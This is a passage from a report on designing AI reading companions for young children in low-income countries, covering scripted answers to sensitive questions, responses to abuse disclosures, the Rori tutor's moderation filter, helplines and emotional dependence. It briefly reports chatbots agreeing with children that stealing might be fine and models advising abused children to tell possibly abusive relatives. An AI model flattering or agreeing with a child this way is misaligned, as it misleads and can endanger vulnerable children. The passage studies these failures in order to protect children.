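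The Rwandan custom also suggests a remedy. The companion can tell a girl to ask her auntie, whose job is already to answer such questions, rather than her parents, who may not answer. A good refusal therefore names a suitable person and tells the child that it was fine to ask. Language models often leave this out. When nothing showed that a child was asking, a quarter of the answers collected by Arif and colleagues were refusals with no guidance.

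### Answering briefly

A short, true answer gives the child what she asked for and shows her that the subject is not shameful. *From Awareness to Practice*, a study of parents and early sexuality education, describes curiosity about bodies as a normal part of development at ages four to six. Children that age piece together their own explanations from fragments they overhear, and can pick up mistakes and stereotypes that way. Chinese research in *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of parents toward sexuality education* similarly argues for parents answering early, since young children already ask where babies come from.

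One objection is that the answer may be too hard for the child to understand. In Driscoll's study, eight of the 24 parents raised this kind of concern, and five worried about replies that put new ideas into a child's head. A true account of sex can confuse a four-year-old and also give them new ideas. Practitioners also told Cha and colleagues that chatbots wrote far too much, and that a child would probably stop after the first paragraph. Long answers are worse when spoken, because a listening child cannot skip ahead.

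The other objection is that the answer may go against what the family or community teaches. Alzahrani and Sharma report that parents and teachers fear a chatbot will contradict a child's religious upbringing before she has learned the basics of her religion. Parents also said that chatbots tended to agree with whatever a child proposed, including on questions such as whether it is fine to steal money.

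A maker can largely answer both objections by having people write the answers in advance. A team could collect the 20 sensitive questions that local children ask most and write one answer for younger children and one for older children, which makes 40 short recordings in each language. Parents, grandparents, teachers and someone who works with girls can review every word. The companion still has to recognise which question the child asked, and when it is unsure it should kindly decline to answer.

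The best policy depends on the type of question. The companion should answer questions about awkward facts briefly if local reviewers can agree on the wording, and kindly decline if they cannot. It should mostly refer children to their families for questions about belief. When a child's safety may be at stake, it should always state the fact that helps protect the child before suggesting an adult to talk to, because that adult could be the one doing the harm.

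### Worked answers for two ages

The answers below are drafts for local reviewers to change. There seems to be no trial of answers like these with young children in Africa or South Asia. Each answer contains a true statement in simple words, reassurance that asking was all right, a limit on what the companion will explain, and a person the child can ask.

| Question | For a four-year-old | For a nine-year-old |
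|---|---|---|
| How are babies made? | "A baby grows in its mother's womb, a special place inside her body. That's a good question. Your mother or auntie can tell you the rest." | "A tiny cell from a man joins a tiny cell from a woman, and a baby starts to grow in her womb. Lots of children wonder about this. Your mother, an aunt or a woman teacher can explain how the cells meet." |
| Can my dead grandmother come back? | "No, she can't come home. Her body has stopped working, and it can't start again. It's all right to be sad. Ask your mother or father where they believe she is now." | "No. When people die, their bodies stop working for good. It's normal to miss her. People believe different things about what comes after, and I can't tell you who is right. Someone in your family can tell you what they believe." |
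| Whose religion is true? | "People have different religions. I can't tell you which is true, but it's fine to ask. Your family can tell you what they believe." | "People have disagreed about that for a very long time, and a reading app can't settle it. It's a serious question. Your parents or a religious teacher you trust can explain what your family believes. You can be kind to people who believe something else." |
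| Must a girl marry young? | "No. Marriage is for grown-ups. It's good that you asked. I'm only an app, so if anyone says you must marry, tell a teacher or an auntie you trust." | "No girl should have to marry while she is a child, even if her family wants it. You did nothing wrong by asking. I can't stop a wedding, but a teacher, an aunt or a health worker you trust may be able to help. Is someone telling you to marry?" |

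**How are babies made?** The answer for the four-year-old covers where a baby grows and leaves out how it got there. If she then asks how, the companion can give her the first sentence of the older child's answer. "Womb" is better than "tummy", because a child who hears "tummy" may think the mother ate the baby. Arif and colleagues use this question to show that a medically accurate answer can still be wrong for a child if it includes adult detail.

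The answer for the older child does not explain the sexual act, which the companion leaves to a person. The people named in that answer suit a girl; a boy might hear "your father or an uncle", since Arif and colleagues, in their rules for Pakistan, recommend modest language and an older relative of the child's own sex. The companion should never tell a child that people don't talk about such things, because abusers rely on that silence.

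**Can my dead grandmother come back?** A 1984 review by Mark Speece and Sandor Brent concluded that most children come to understand between the ages of about five and seven that death is permanent, that the body stops working, and that everyone dies, though most of the children studied lived in modern cities. A four-year-old may therefore hear "she can't come home" and ask again the next day, and needs the same plain answer each time. Specialists in childhood bereavement commonly advise against saying that a dead person has "gone to sleep", because a small child may take it literally and become afraid of going to bed.

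The companion's answers about death state what happens to the body and leave the rest to the family. A 2008 study by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris supports this division. In a rural community in Madagascar that honours its ancestors, they found that seven-year-olds consistently said body and mind stop at death, while five-year-olds had no settled view. Older children and adults agreed that most functions stop, but many said that some mental functions continue, especially after hearing a story about the ancestors. People can evidently believe that the body stops working and that something of the person continues, so a companion can tell a child that his grandmother's body has stopped working without denying that she is an ancestor or in heaven.

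**Whose religion is true?** The only true answer the app can give is that people have different religions, and even that may offend. A devout parent may want the app to say that the family's own faith is true, and may worry that "people have different religions" will lead the child to doubt it. A faith school could reasonably ask for a version that begins "Muslims believe that there is one God", which people of any religion can accept as a description of Islam. The app should not add that other children's beliefs are false, because some of those children will also be using it. It also should not use a language model to quote scripture or give religious rulings, given the mistakes that Saudi users found.

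The companion also should not guess a child's religion. In the rules that Arif and colleagues wrote for Nigeria, names such as Aisha and Chioma are clues to a child's religion and region, but under the Pakistani rules the companion should not assume that a child is Sunni. The Pakistani approach is safer. A companion that guesses wrong could tell a Christian child what "your" mosque teaches, and it gains little from guessing right.

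**Must a girl marry young?** For this question, unlike the others, the usual advice to ask a parent may be dangerous, because the girl's parents may be arranging the marriage. The answer begins with a plain statement against child marriage and names people outside the immediate household whom the child can ask. It does not rely on the law, since minimum ages and exceptions vary. Arif and colleagues note that only about three-quarters of Nigeria's states have adopted the national Child Rights Act, and that child marriage rates exceed 40% in some northern states.

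The answer for the older child ends with a question because a nine-year-old who asks this may be talking about herself. UNFPA lists child, early and forced marriage among the forms of gender-based violence that children aged 9 to 12 should learn to recognise. If the child answers yes, the companion should treat that as a disclosure.

Several children of different ages may share one phone, and the companion often won't know which of them is speaking. When it doesn't know, it should start with the answer meant for a younger child, which does no harm to a nine-year-old, and let the child ask for more. After one or two further questions it should stop explaining and name the adult again, because some models, especially the weaker ones, gave worse answers as a simulated child kept asking.

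### Which customs a companion should follow

Some parents would object to any fixed list of answers, including these. The advocacy group C-Fam, which opposes the United Nations guidance, complains in *UN Agency Defies General Assembly, Promotes "Comprehensive Sexuality Education"* that the document barely acknowledges guidance from parents and legal guardians. The complaint has some merit for an AI companion, because parents can question a teacher or read a textbook but may never hear what a phone tells their daughter, and the company that wrote the reply may be on another continent. Saudi parents told Alzahrani and Sharma that the technology was "not from here" and that they wanted to choose its topics.

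A community rarely has one view for a companion to follow. In the country comparisons by Arif and colleagues, the Pakistani raters agreed with each other 60% of the time and the Indian raters 48%. An outsider's idea of a local norm can also be a stereotype. A Saudi child asked ChatGPT whether men are in charge of women, and it said yes. Alzahrani and Sharma describe that reply as troubling because of its effect on how boys treat their sisters, though a developer in California might have thought it culturally appropriate.

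Full parental control would also leave some children worse off. Alzahrani and Sharma warn that if adults reject every religious question put to AI, children may stop asking their real questions about faith and look for answers online unsupervised. A father who plans to marry off his daughter at 13 could block the answers about child marriage that she most needs.

A workable rule is that the companion should follow local custom on who explains something, when, and in what words, but should not tell a child something false or leave her unprotected, even if custom calls for it. The companion can use respectful forms of address, call a neighbour "auntie", speak modestly about the body and leave a grandfather to explain the meaning of death. Parents can set it to kindly decline the question about babies. No setting should stop it from answering the question about marriage, or let it tell a child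 that she deserved a beating, that girls are worth less than boys, or that another religion's followers are bad people.

In parts of southern Nigeria, adults accuse children of being witches, often children who are orphaned, disabled or epileptic. Arif and colleagues' rules for Nigeria allow an answer to respect prayer and pastoral care but not to support the accusation. If a boy with epilepsy asks whether he is a witch, the companion should say, "No. You are not a witch, and being ill is not your fault. A doctor or nurse can help with your illness." It does not need to dispute his family's other beliefs about spirits.

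UNFPA wants five- to eight-year-olds to know which parts of the body are private and how to tell an adult about a touch that makes them uncomfortable. Some families never name those parts, out of modesty. A companion can respect this by using a polite local word, as long as a nurse or teacher would understand it too. If no such word exists, the child's need to describe what happened to her should come before the family's embarrassment.

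A reading companion sometimes has to say less to protect a child. In Pakistan, an accusation of blasphemy can lead to a death sentence or a mob attack, so the rules for that country penalise any answer that encourages a child to question Islam in public. The companion can still treat the child's doubts as normal and suggest talking to a trusted relative, but it should not urge the child to raise them with the whole class.

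A companion should also keep ordinary sensitive questions out of any history that other users can open, and should not automatically alert the phone's owner about them. Most parents in Driscoll's study wanted an alert when a child asked about something sensitive, and one Saudi parent learned from the chat history that a child was being bullied. But a child in the Saudi study thought ChatGPT shouldn't save chats at all, because they could contain personal things. On a family's only phone, an alert about the marriage question could go to the person arranging the wedding.

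## When a child reports harm

If the girl who asked why her uncle hits people says that something did happen, her answer is a disclosure, even if she does not mean it as a report or is talking about her little brother or her mother. A disclosure may also be only an odd remark in the middle of a story, such as "I don't like it when Uncle sleeps here."

### Why young children tell only part of it

By one estimate in *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*, 25% to 35% of sexually abused children are under six. Children of that age are also less likely than older ones to tell someone about abuse on purpose. *And Then He Hit Me* (Røed, Baugerud and colleagues, 2025) examined police interviews in Norway with 131 children aged three to six, all of whom eventually described physical or sexual abuse. On average, the child first mentioned the abuse after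 about 89 questions and answers, even though the interviewers were specially trained and already knew what they were looking for. The study left out children who never described abuse, so it probably understates how hard it is for a small child to tell someone.

A four-year-old may not know that what an adult does to her is wrong. The abuser may call it something special, ask her to keep it secret, or threaten someone she loves. These pressures are strongest when the abuser lives with her. About 90% of the Norwegian cases involved suspected abuse within the family.

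Harm often comes to light without the child deciding to tell anyone. *Approaches to Assessment and Intervention with Children and Young People* describes disclosure as a process rather than a single event. It cites a study of more than 1,700 case files in which over half the cases came out by accident or through a witness. Some children may also reveal a few details first to see how the listener reacts. *Do children unintentionally report maltreatment?* suggests this as one possible explanation for partial disclosures but does not test it.

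A companion will rarely hear a clear sentence like "My uncle hurts me." A child is more likely to hint at the harm. The speech recogniser may garble the hint, and the child may not repeat it.

### What the companion should do

Suppose a six-year-old makes a remark about her uncle sleeping in the house. A word list would miss it because every word is harmless. A language model might detect a possible concern, but she may only mean that he snores. The companion can reply kindly even on very weak evidence, because a kind reply does no harm if nothing is wrong, but it needs stronger evidence before it involves anyone else.

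The companion should play a short, calm reply that a person recorded in advance: "Thank you for telling me. If someone hurts you or makes you feel scared, it isn't your fault." The Department for Education wants products to respond to distress in supportive language that does not validate what the learner says. This reply meets that requirement because it is true whatever happened to the child.

When a child reports harm, the companion should stop asking questions. If it cannot tell whether a remark is a disclosure, one gentle question is reasonable, but if the child says yes, it should leave any further questions to a person. Røed and colleagues found that even Norwegian police officers who had taken two courses of about 420 hours each asked young children leading questions. If the companion asks "Did he touch you?", it may suggest the answer to the child, and a court may later doubt her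 account as a result. The children in the study, including the three-year-olds, could describe what had happened, so their evidence is worth protecting.

If the girl says "Don't tell Mama", the companion must not promise to keep a secret. If the maker has staff who review such conversations, it can truthfully say, "I can't promise to keep this secret. Someone whose job is to help children may need to know." If nobody reviews them, it should say, "I'm only an app, and I can't send anyone to help you." A child who believes that the phone has passed on her message may not tell anyone else.

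Next, the app should suggest that the child tell an adult other than the person harming her: "Tell a grown-up you feel safe with, who isn't the person who hurt you. If they don't listen, tell another one." The app can then offer the story again or let her stop.

The software should alert a human reviewer if there is one. The alert should contain only a case number and the level of urgency, because other people may see the reviewer's emails or text messages. The reviewer can then log in to hear the child's words and whatever the companion said just before them. A short recording is safer than a transcript alone, especially in a language like Bambara that speech recognition software transcribes poorly. Nothing should remain on the phone, and the maker should delete the recording once the reviewer has dealt with the case or passed it on.

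Any follow-up should come from a person. The companion should not open the next session by asking about the uncle, who may be sitting beside her. If she brings him up again, it should respond as carefully as it did the first time, since she may be revealing what happened a little at a time.

### The Rori deployment

Rori is a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, used mostly by low-income middle-school pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. These pupils are older than most users of a reading companion, and they type their messages. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel (2024) describe adding a chat to Rori that used GPT-3.5 to encourage pupils to believe that practice would make them better at mathematics. The chat followed a set order of topics for at most ten turns.

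The system checked every message, from pupil or model, against a list of unambiguous curse words and then with a moderation model from OpenAI. The moderation model scored each message from 0 to 1 for 11 kinds of harmful content, and the system acted when a score passed a set threshold. It treated most flagged messages as low risk, dropping them and asking the pupil to continue with a more suitable message.

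The system treated threats, self-harm and sexual content involving minors as high risk. In these cases it ended the chat at once with a fixed message telling the pupil that "a real person needs to look at this" and might get in touch. Staff received an alert by email, and Rori would not reply again until someone had reviewed the conversation.

To set the thresholds, 17 educators and designers tried to provoke the system in 57 conversations, and found 39 messages that it should have flagged. The filter then flagged nothing in a classroom test with 109 pupils. Between 13 February and 1 May 2024, 8,168 students sent 54,384 messages in 8,755 conversations. The filter flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 of these messages, mostly for harassment or sexual content. It rated only one message as high risk, and that was a false alarm. The pupil had used violent language that deserved a correction, but showed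 no sign of self-harm.

These results show that the chat was orderly and that staff could easily keep up with the alerts, but not that the filter would catch a disclosure. A moderation model is designed to detect harmful content, and a child can hint at abuse without saying anything harmful, as in "I don't like it when Uncle sleeps here." After the classroom test, Levonian and Henkel read 100 randomly chosen conversations and found nothing that the filter had missed. For the much larger deployment, they describe checking pupils' messages only in conversations that the filter had flagged or scored fairly high, so nobody knows how many hints it missed.

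Many of Rori's pupils had probably experienced harm they could have disclosed. *Disclosure, reporting and help seeking among child survivors of violence* (Pereira, Peterman and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys in six low- and middle-income countries in which 50% to 84% of 13- to 17-year-olds had experienced physical violence. None of Rori's four main countries was among the six, but if its pupils were at all similar, thousands of them had suffered violence. Either they did not mention it to Rori, a mathematics tutor, or the filter did not detect it.

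### Should the chat stop?

Levonian and Henkel argue that when a child may be in danger, it is more ethical to end the chat and refer it to a person than to let a language model generate a reply. Their case is strong for GPT-3.5, which did not address the problem or gave an evasive answer in three of the 40 unflagged conversations where a pupil's message called for caution or correction. Newer models would probably do better, but a single careless reply can do lasting damage to an abused child, and a fixed message avoids that risk.

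But they call their own approach "not ideal" and suggest that a person could take over in the same chat, or that the system could connect the pupil with someone at school. Their message also didn't name anyone the pupil could turn to that evening, and the silence that followed might feel like a punishment for telling. The pupil who set off the false alarm lost the tutor too, at least until a member of staff had checked.

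After a child reports harm, the model should stop generating replies, but the companion should not end the conversation. It can still play recorded replies, name a safe person and go back to the story. If the companion stops "until someone has reviewed this", a six-year-old will not understand why, and she may conclude that she broke the phone.

### Why "tell your parents" cannot be the default

Arif and colleagues looked at 65 answers to questions in which a parent or other relative might be the source of the harm. In 16 of them (24.6%), the model recommended a parent or family member without any qualification. Only 20 (30.8%) explicitly named an outside or uninvolved adult, so at least 29 did neither. With so few answers, the true rate of unqualified recommendations could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 36%, but even 16% would be alarming in an app that many children use. The Llama models,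 which include some of the few small enough to run on a phone, made this mistake especially often.

Training can teach a model to name a safe alternative, such as a teacher or school nurse. KIDLlama, which Arif and colleagues retrained for children, did so in all 16 of its answers to questions of this kind, while the model it was built from did so in none.

The English standards have the same gap. They call for products to always direct a distressed learner to human help, and list "teachers, family, peers, or crisis services", with no exception for a relative who is causing the distress.

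A parent who did not cause the harm may still fail to help. *Disclosure pathways and correlates of child sexual abuse among secondary school adolescents* describes 28 pupils in Sokoto, northern Nigeria, who had told someone about sexual abuse. They had most often told their mothers (11 pupils). Ten of the 28 said the listener did not believe them, nine said they were told to keep it secret, and five said they were scolded. One went to hospital. *Unveiling Child Sexual Abuse Disclosure in China* reports similar responses in accounts that survivors posted online. Of 38 children who told family or friends, 26 met with ridicule, blame, disbelief or silence. Both samples are small, and people who were badly treated may be more likely to write about it online.

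The companion should not steer children away from their mothers, who are often the first adults they tell. It should therefore describe a safe person before giving examples, and tell the child to try again if the first adult does nothing. The examples can then follow local custom. In their rules for Pakistan, Arif and colleagues prefer a private conversation with an older woman, such as an aunt or a female teacher, because a public accusation can turn the family's anger about its honour against the girl. In their rules for Nigeria, they warn that a wealthy uncle or a titled pastor may be the abuser.

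### Whom children tell

No survey seems to cover whom children of reading-companion age in these countries tell about harm. The nearest evidence is in the table, which gives results from Pereira and colleagues for 13- to 17-year-olds who had experienced physical or sexual violence.

| Country and year | Told family, friends or others informally | Knew where to get formal help | Received formal help |
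|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2010 | 32% | 16% | 2% |
| Malawi, 2013 | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| Nigeria, 2014 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Tanzania, 2009 | 42% | Not asked | 11% |

In each of the four countries, at most about one in nine abused teenagers got help from a clinic, the police, a social worker or a similar service. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Tanzanian ones and the first Kenyan one cover only sexual violence. All the surveys are more than ten years old.

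Newer figures on online sexual abuse look similar. Ghai, Vuorre and colleagues (2026), in *Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia*, analysed surveys from 2020 and 2021 of 11,912 internet users aged 12 to 17 in six African and six Southeast Asian countries. Of those who had experienced such abuse, 51% had told nobody. Friends were told most often (46%), compared with 21% for mothers and 20% for fathers. Only 9% had told a teacher, and 3% each had told the police, a helpline or a social worker.

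Ghai and colleagues asked the young people why they had kept quiet. The most common reason, given for 38% of the undisclosed incidents, was that they did not know where to go or whom to tell. Shame or embarrassment came second, at 20%. An app can at least tell a child whom to go to, but information is not enough on its own. Pereira and colleagues cite a South African study in which 99% of children knew of services, yet only 20% of those who had been abused disclosed the abuse and used the services.

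### Helplines and reporting duties

Where a free child helpline exists, its number is the obvious thing for a companion to offer. In Child Helpline International's *EVERY CALL MATTERS* (2026), Michael Marwa, who represents Africa's helplines, reports that only 31 of the African Union's 55 member states have a working national child helpline. These helplines receive about three million contacts a year. In India, by contrast, the 1098 helpline runs day and night in all 36 states and territories and connects to the national emergency number, according to a government reply in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament (2024).

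A helpline can go largely unused. Bangladesh also has a 1098 line, which took 101 abuse-related calls between January and 10 June, according to IANS's *Rising child labour in Bangladesh sparks concern over exploitation, workplace abuse* (2026). The same article cites a survey in which nearly half of child domestic workers in Dhaka faced abuse, so the low number of calls can hardly mean that abuse is rare.

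Small children are also unlikely to ring a helpline. In Child Helpline International's *Voices of Children & Young People Around the World*, which covers 83 helplines in 2024, the largest group of callers was aged 13 to 15. A six-year-old on a borrowed phone would have to dial the number and explain herself to a stranger, and the call would leave a record for the phone's owner to find. The number is more useful to the adult she tells. The companion can say, "Your grandmother can ring 1098 and ask what to do", but before recording that sentence, the maker should test the line by ringing it at night and in the local language.

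A person who learns of abuse may have a legal duty to report it. India's Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act 2012 requires anyone who knows of a sexual offence against a child to tell the police, and anyone who doesn't can be imprisoned for up to six months. South African law places a similar duty on anyone who knows of or suspects such an offence, and also requires teachers, nurses, social workers and some other professionals to report serious physical abuse and deliberate neglect. Tanzania's Law of the Child Act 2009 requires any member of the community with evidence that a child's rights are being violated to inform the local authorities.

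These laws were written for people, and it is unclear whether a company "knows" of an offence when only its software has processed the child's words. Once a reviewer has listened to the recording, the company will find it hard to claim that it didn't know. It may then have to call the police even when the reviewer thinks that speaking privately to the grandmother would be safer. This gives companies a reason not to listen at all. Funders or ministries should therefore require human review for any companion that holds conversations. Before launch, the company should agree with a local lawyer and child-protection workers on whom a reviewer will call.

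### Alerts where there is no safeguarding lead

Under the English standards, a product must confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before it starts working, and serious alerts must reach the lead within an agreed time. This could work in a Kenyan school where a head teacher has agreed to take the role, but it makes no sense in a household where the only contact is the phone's owner.

Sending the alert to the owner anyway would be the worst choice. If the owner is the abuser, or tells him, the girl is in more danger than if she had never spoken. The owner is often her mother, who may be the person most able to protect her, but an automatic message takes away the girl's choice to tell her mother herself when she judges it safe.

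For children at home, the maker has to find someone else to take the alerts. It could train its own staff, as Rori's makers did, or pay a local charity or the district's social workers. The English rule about confirming the contact before activation is worth keeping here. A named person in each district should answer a test alert before the app offers conversation there, and the app should switch conversation off if later tests go unanswered. Where nobody can take the alerts, the companion should stick to fixed text, which gives a child less reason to confide in it. Some children will still try, and they should hear the recorded advice to tell a grown-up they feel safe with.

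Well-funded services also fail some of the children who contact them. *NSPCC admits failing to report high-risk child contacts to councils* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the British children's charity referred itself to the regulator after finding that it had not passed on contacts from children it had classed as high-risk. In Australia, 328,424 children contacted Kids Helpline in one year, but only two in five reached a counsellor, according to SBS's *More than half the calls to Kids Helpline go unanswered. Here's why*. A small reading charity should not assume it will do better, so its companion should never tell a child that help is on the way.

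### Which mistakes cost most

Suppose 100,000 conversations contain ten real disclosures. A detector catches eight of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other conversations. The reviewer gets 108 alerts, of which 100 are false. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 18 hours, which is a small amount of work to find eight children who may be in danger. Rori's filter raised only about 11 high-risk alerts per 100,000 conversations, so its staff could have handled a much more sensitive detector.

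If the software sent the same 100 false alarms straight to the police, officers would question families who had done nothing, over words that the speech recogniser may have produced in error, and parents would stop letting their children use the app. So a maker should let the detector flag freely, but only a person should decide whether to contact anyone outside the organisation.

If the companion misses a child's disclosure, she may be no worse off than if she had no app. But if she finally says something and the phone tells her to read the line again, she may decide that telling is useless. An unanswered alert is worse when the companion has led her to expect help, because she may wait for it instead of going to her grandmother. An alert that reaches the abuser can get her beaten or silenced for good. A maker with no safe person to receive alerts should therefore send none and accept missed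 cases.

For the children it misses, the companion can still add a story to its library about a girl who has a bad secret, tells an aunt who doesn't listen, and then tells a teacher who does. Ghai and colleagues found that young people who knew where to seek help were more likely to tell someone, though the link was weaker in their most cautious analysis and does not prove that the knowledge caused them to tell. The story costs little and works without the internet. Because every child gets it, an uncle who finds it on the phone will learn nothing about the child from it.

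## Dependence on the companion

A five-year-old who says goodnight to the elephant in her reading app is probably just fond of it. If she cannot fall asleep without it, she may depend on it. Her behaviour in the app can look the same in both cases.

### Liking, habit, dependence and over-reliance

Liking a character means enjoying its company, and having a habit means expecting the session at its usual time. Emotional dependence means relying on the companion for comfort or company in a way that displaces people or distresses the child when it ends. Over-reliance means that during the lesson the child lets the companion do the reading or thinking she needs to practise. This can happen even when a child doesn't much like the character. For example, a boy who finds an elephant character silly can still wait for it to read every hard word.

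| | A sign in a five-year-old | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | She greets the elephant and draws it, then goes off to play when the story ends | She may be copying an older sister |
| Habit | She brings her mother the phone every evening, but plays something else if the battery is flat | She may want the phone for videos |
| Emotional dependence | For weeks, when hurt or frightened, she asks for the companion and not her grandmother | Her grandmother may be ill or short-tempered |
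| Over-reliance | She waits for the app to say words that she read by herself last week | She may be tired, or think the app didn't hear her |

Crying when the phone is taken away is the most ambiguous sign of dependence, because small children also cry when someone shuts a picture book halfway through. Hugging the phone or telling it "I love you" is weak evidence too, since five-year-olds do the same with teddy bears. A better sign is that the child turns to people less than she used to, which only someone who lives with her can see.

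Time also helps to separate fondness from dependence. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) sets four criteria that a bond with a machine must meet to count as an attachment. The person must try to stay near the machine, suffer when separated from it, maintain the bond over time, and feel that the relationship matters. A proper test therefore takes months, so that the novelty can wear off, and includes a break in contact. In poor households, contact often stops without a researcher arranging it, because the phone breaks or the money for data runs out. A child who is still miserable two weeks later may have been dependent on the companion, while one who asks for it twice and then forgets it was hardly dependent.

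### The English rules and an elephant called Appu

The Department for Education covers emotional dependence and over-reliance in separate sections of its standards. Under the section on emotional dependence, a product should not imply that it has feelings, consciousness or personhood. It should avoid names, avatars and characters that give that impression, except in time-limited, clearly framed roleplay that serves the teaching, such as practising a foreign language. It should also avoid sentences beginning "I think", questions that draw out personal matters, and remarks like "You can trust me". It should have default time limits and should not change its manner when a learner tries to leave.

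To limit over-reliance, the companion should first ask the child to try, then give hints or partial steps, and show the full answer only after a genuine attempt. It should also count how often children ask it to do the work for them.

In her January 2026 *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Phillipson argued on behalf of the government that a machine that mimics human social cues can foster unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure in children. She also argued that pupils learn when they make a real effort before receiving help.

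Appu, the voice tutor for Indian three- to six-year-olds, follows some of these rules and ignores others.

| English standards | Appu |
|---|---|
| No character that suggests a person, outside short teaching roleplay | A permanent character with an elephant's name |
| No attempt to build a personal relationship | Its makers call it "a friend" |
| Default time limits | One structured session a day, about 15 minutes |
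| Hints before answers | A playful hint when the child hesitates |

Rocket Learning chose the name "Appu", a term of endearment that parents in India use. Sunil told Google that the team wanted something children "would instantly trust and embrace", which is almost exactly what the English standards try to prevent. But those standards do not bind a company in India, and Sunil was describing how the makers see Appu. His remark does not show that Appu tells children it is their friend.

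The daily limit may protect a child better than changing the companion's name. A child has more opportunity to become dependent on a nameless voice that talks for three hours than on an elephant character that stops after 15 minutes.

England's education department suggests that products describe themselves in phrases like "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data", which five-year-olds will not understand. "I'm a reading app" tells a child more about what she is talking to, even though it contains the word "I", so the replies proposed in earlier sections use "I".

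### Does a warm character help a child learn?

The case for a warm character like Appu is that children pay more attention to a character they like, and attention helps them learn. *DinoCompanion* (2025) describes a robot whose designers go further and base it on attachment theory, the psychiatrist John Bowlby's account of how children develop through consistent, sensitive care. They argue that most AI companions for children lack any such grounding. Bowlby's theory explains why a small child needs somebody reliable, but a character on a phone that her mother takes to work every morning is a poor candidate for that role.

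The evidence that liking a character makes children pay more attention is mixed. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, a 2017 experiment, 45 preschool children heard a robot tell a story in either a lively voice or a flat one. Children who heard the lively voice paid more attention and told longer versions of the story some weeks later. But the two groups said they liked the robot about equally, so the extra attention seems to have come from the way the robot told the story.

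*Reading socially* followed 24 older children, aged 10 to 12, who did guided reading at home for two weeks, some with a companion robot and some on paper. The children with the robot read about as often, and for about as long, as those reading on paper.

Liking can also turn into dislike. University of Washington researchers gave AI toys to eight children, who began by asking the toys introductory questions. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that their curiosity later turned to frustration and dislike. A companion that mishears Bambara or Urdu will lose a child's goodwill faster than one that hears English well. In a 2014 comparison by Suleman Shahid, Emiel Krahmer and Marc Swerts, Pakistani children expected more of a robot's social abilities than Dutch children did, and were more disappointed when it failed to understand them.

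The link between attention and learning has better support. Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or from a voice agent with no body or face. Within each group, the reader either stopped to ask questions and respond to the answers, or read without stopping. The questions improved children's understanding of the story whether the adult or the agent asked them. Children who heard questions from the agent also talked more about the story and less about other things, which the team had proposed as the reason dialogue helps.

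The children in that experiment came from middle-class American communities, and most spoke English at home. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested the same four combinations with children closer to those in this report: 148 children from poorer families in Beijing, almost six years old on average. The chatbot's questions helped about as much as a person's did. But the gain in comprehension went to children whose language was already good, so the children who most need a companion may gain least from its questions.

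Studies comparing AI companions with parents have had mixed results. In *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading*, 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language understood more after reading with an AI than with a parent, and did about as well in vocabulary and retelling. *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that Chinese kindergartners had better listening comprehension with parents than with AI. A parent reading in a foreign language may be at a disadvantage that a Bambara-speaking grandmother telling a story in her own language would not have.

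These experiments support using good questions and a lively voice, but not making the companion behave like a friend. Xu's and Cheng's teams varied the questions and the partner, and the robot study varied the voice. To test the effect of friendship, researchers would have to change only whether the companion has a name and acts fond of the child, keeping the questions and voice the same. The child's attention might even go to the elephant instead of the page. A maker can get most of the learning benefit by paying a good storyteller to record the text and a teacher to write the questions.

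### From warmth to trust, disclosure and fewer people

The opposing argument is that a child comes to trust a warm character, so she tells it things she would otherwise tell a person, and in time it takes the place of people.

Some evidence supports the first two steps. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) cites a study in which children told a friendly-looking robot more about their mental health than they told an adult. Warmth may also make a child slower to doubt a wrong correction, though the trust experiments described earlier varied the speaker's accuracy, not its friendliness.

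A girl whose uncle hits her may first disclose it to a reading companion she trusts, and this can help her if an adult receives what she says. Confiding becomes harmful when nobody does, as is usual with an app used at home. A maker with no one to take alerts therefore has a stronger reason than a school with a safeguarding lead to avoid a tone that invites children to confide.

Evidence that companions displace contact with people comes mostly from much older users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, and less contact with people accounted for the link. The finding is less certain because nearly two-thirds of the users did not answer the second survey, and because people who are already withdrawing from others may turn to chatbots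 more. It is a reason to worry about open-ended companionship, but it is weak evidence of how 15 minutes of stories would affect a five-year-old.

There is hardly any evidence either way for young children. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases, found 346 results, and kept seven studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under. Those studies contained little or nothing about the toys' effects on development or mental health.

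How much a short session displaces depends on what the child used to do in that time. Fifteen minutes is only 2% of the roughly 13 hours a five-year-old is awake, but the loss is larger if her grandmother used to tell her a story then.

A companion can also draw parents into a child's reading. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024), Ying Xu describes an AI version of a well-loved Sesame Street character that read a book with children and prompted their parents to join the discussion. Her team found that it supported the children's language and led to richer family conversation. The children's affection for the character helped their parents take part. The same design could work with a mother who cannot read, if the character asks her about something in the picture or about her own goats.

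### The Cambridge study of a talking toy

The Cambridge study of Gabbo, the toy that answered "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines, is the closest look so far at how very young children treat a talking machine. The researchers worked in areas of high disadvantage. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, they surveyed early-years educators, held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 charity leaders, and filmed 14 children playing with the toy at children's centres in London. They then interviewed each child with a parent, using a drawing activity to help the child talk. Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* gives the children's ages as three to five.

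Children hugged and kissed the toy, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might only reflect the children's vivid imaginations. A practitioner worried about a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't".

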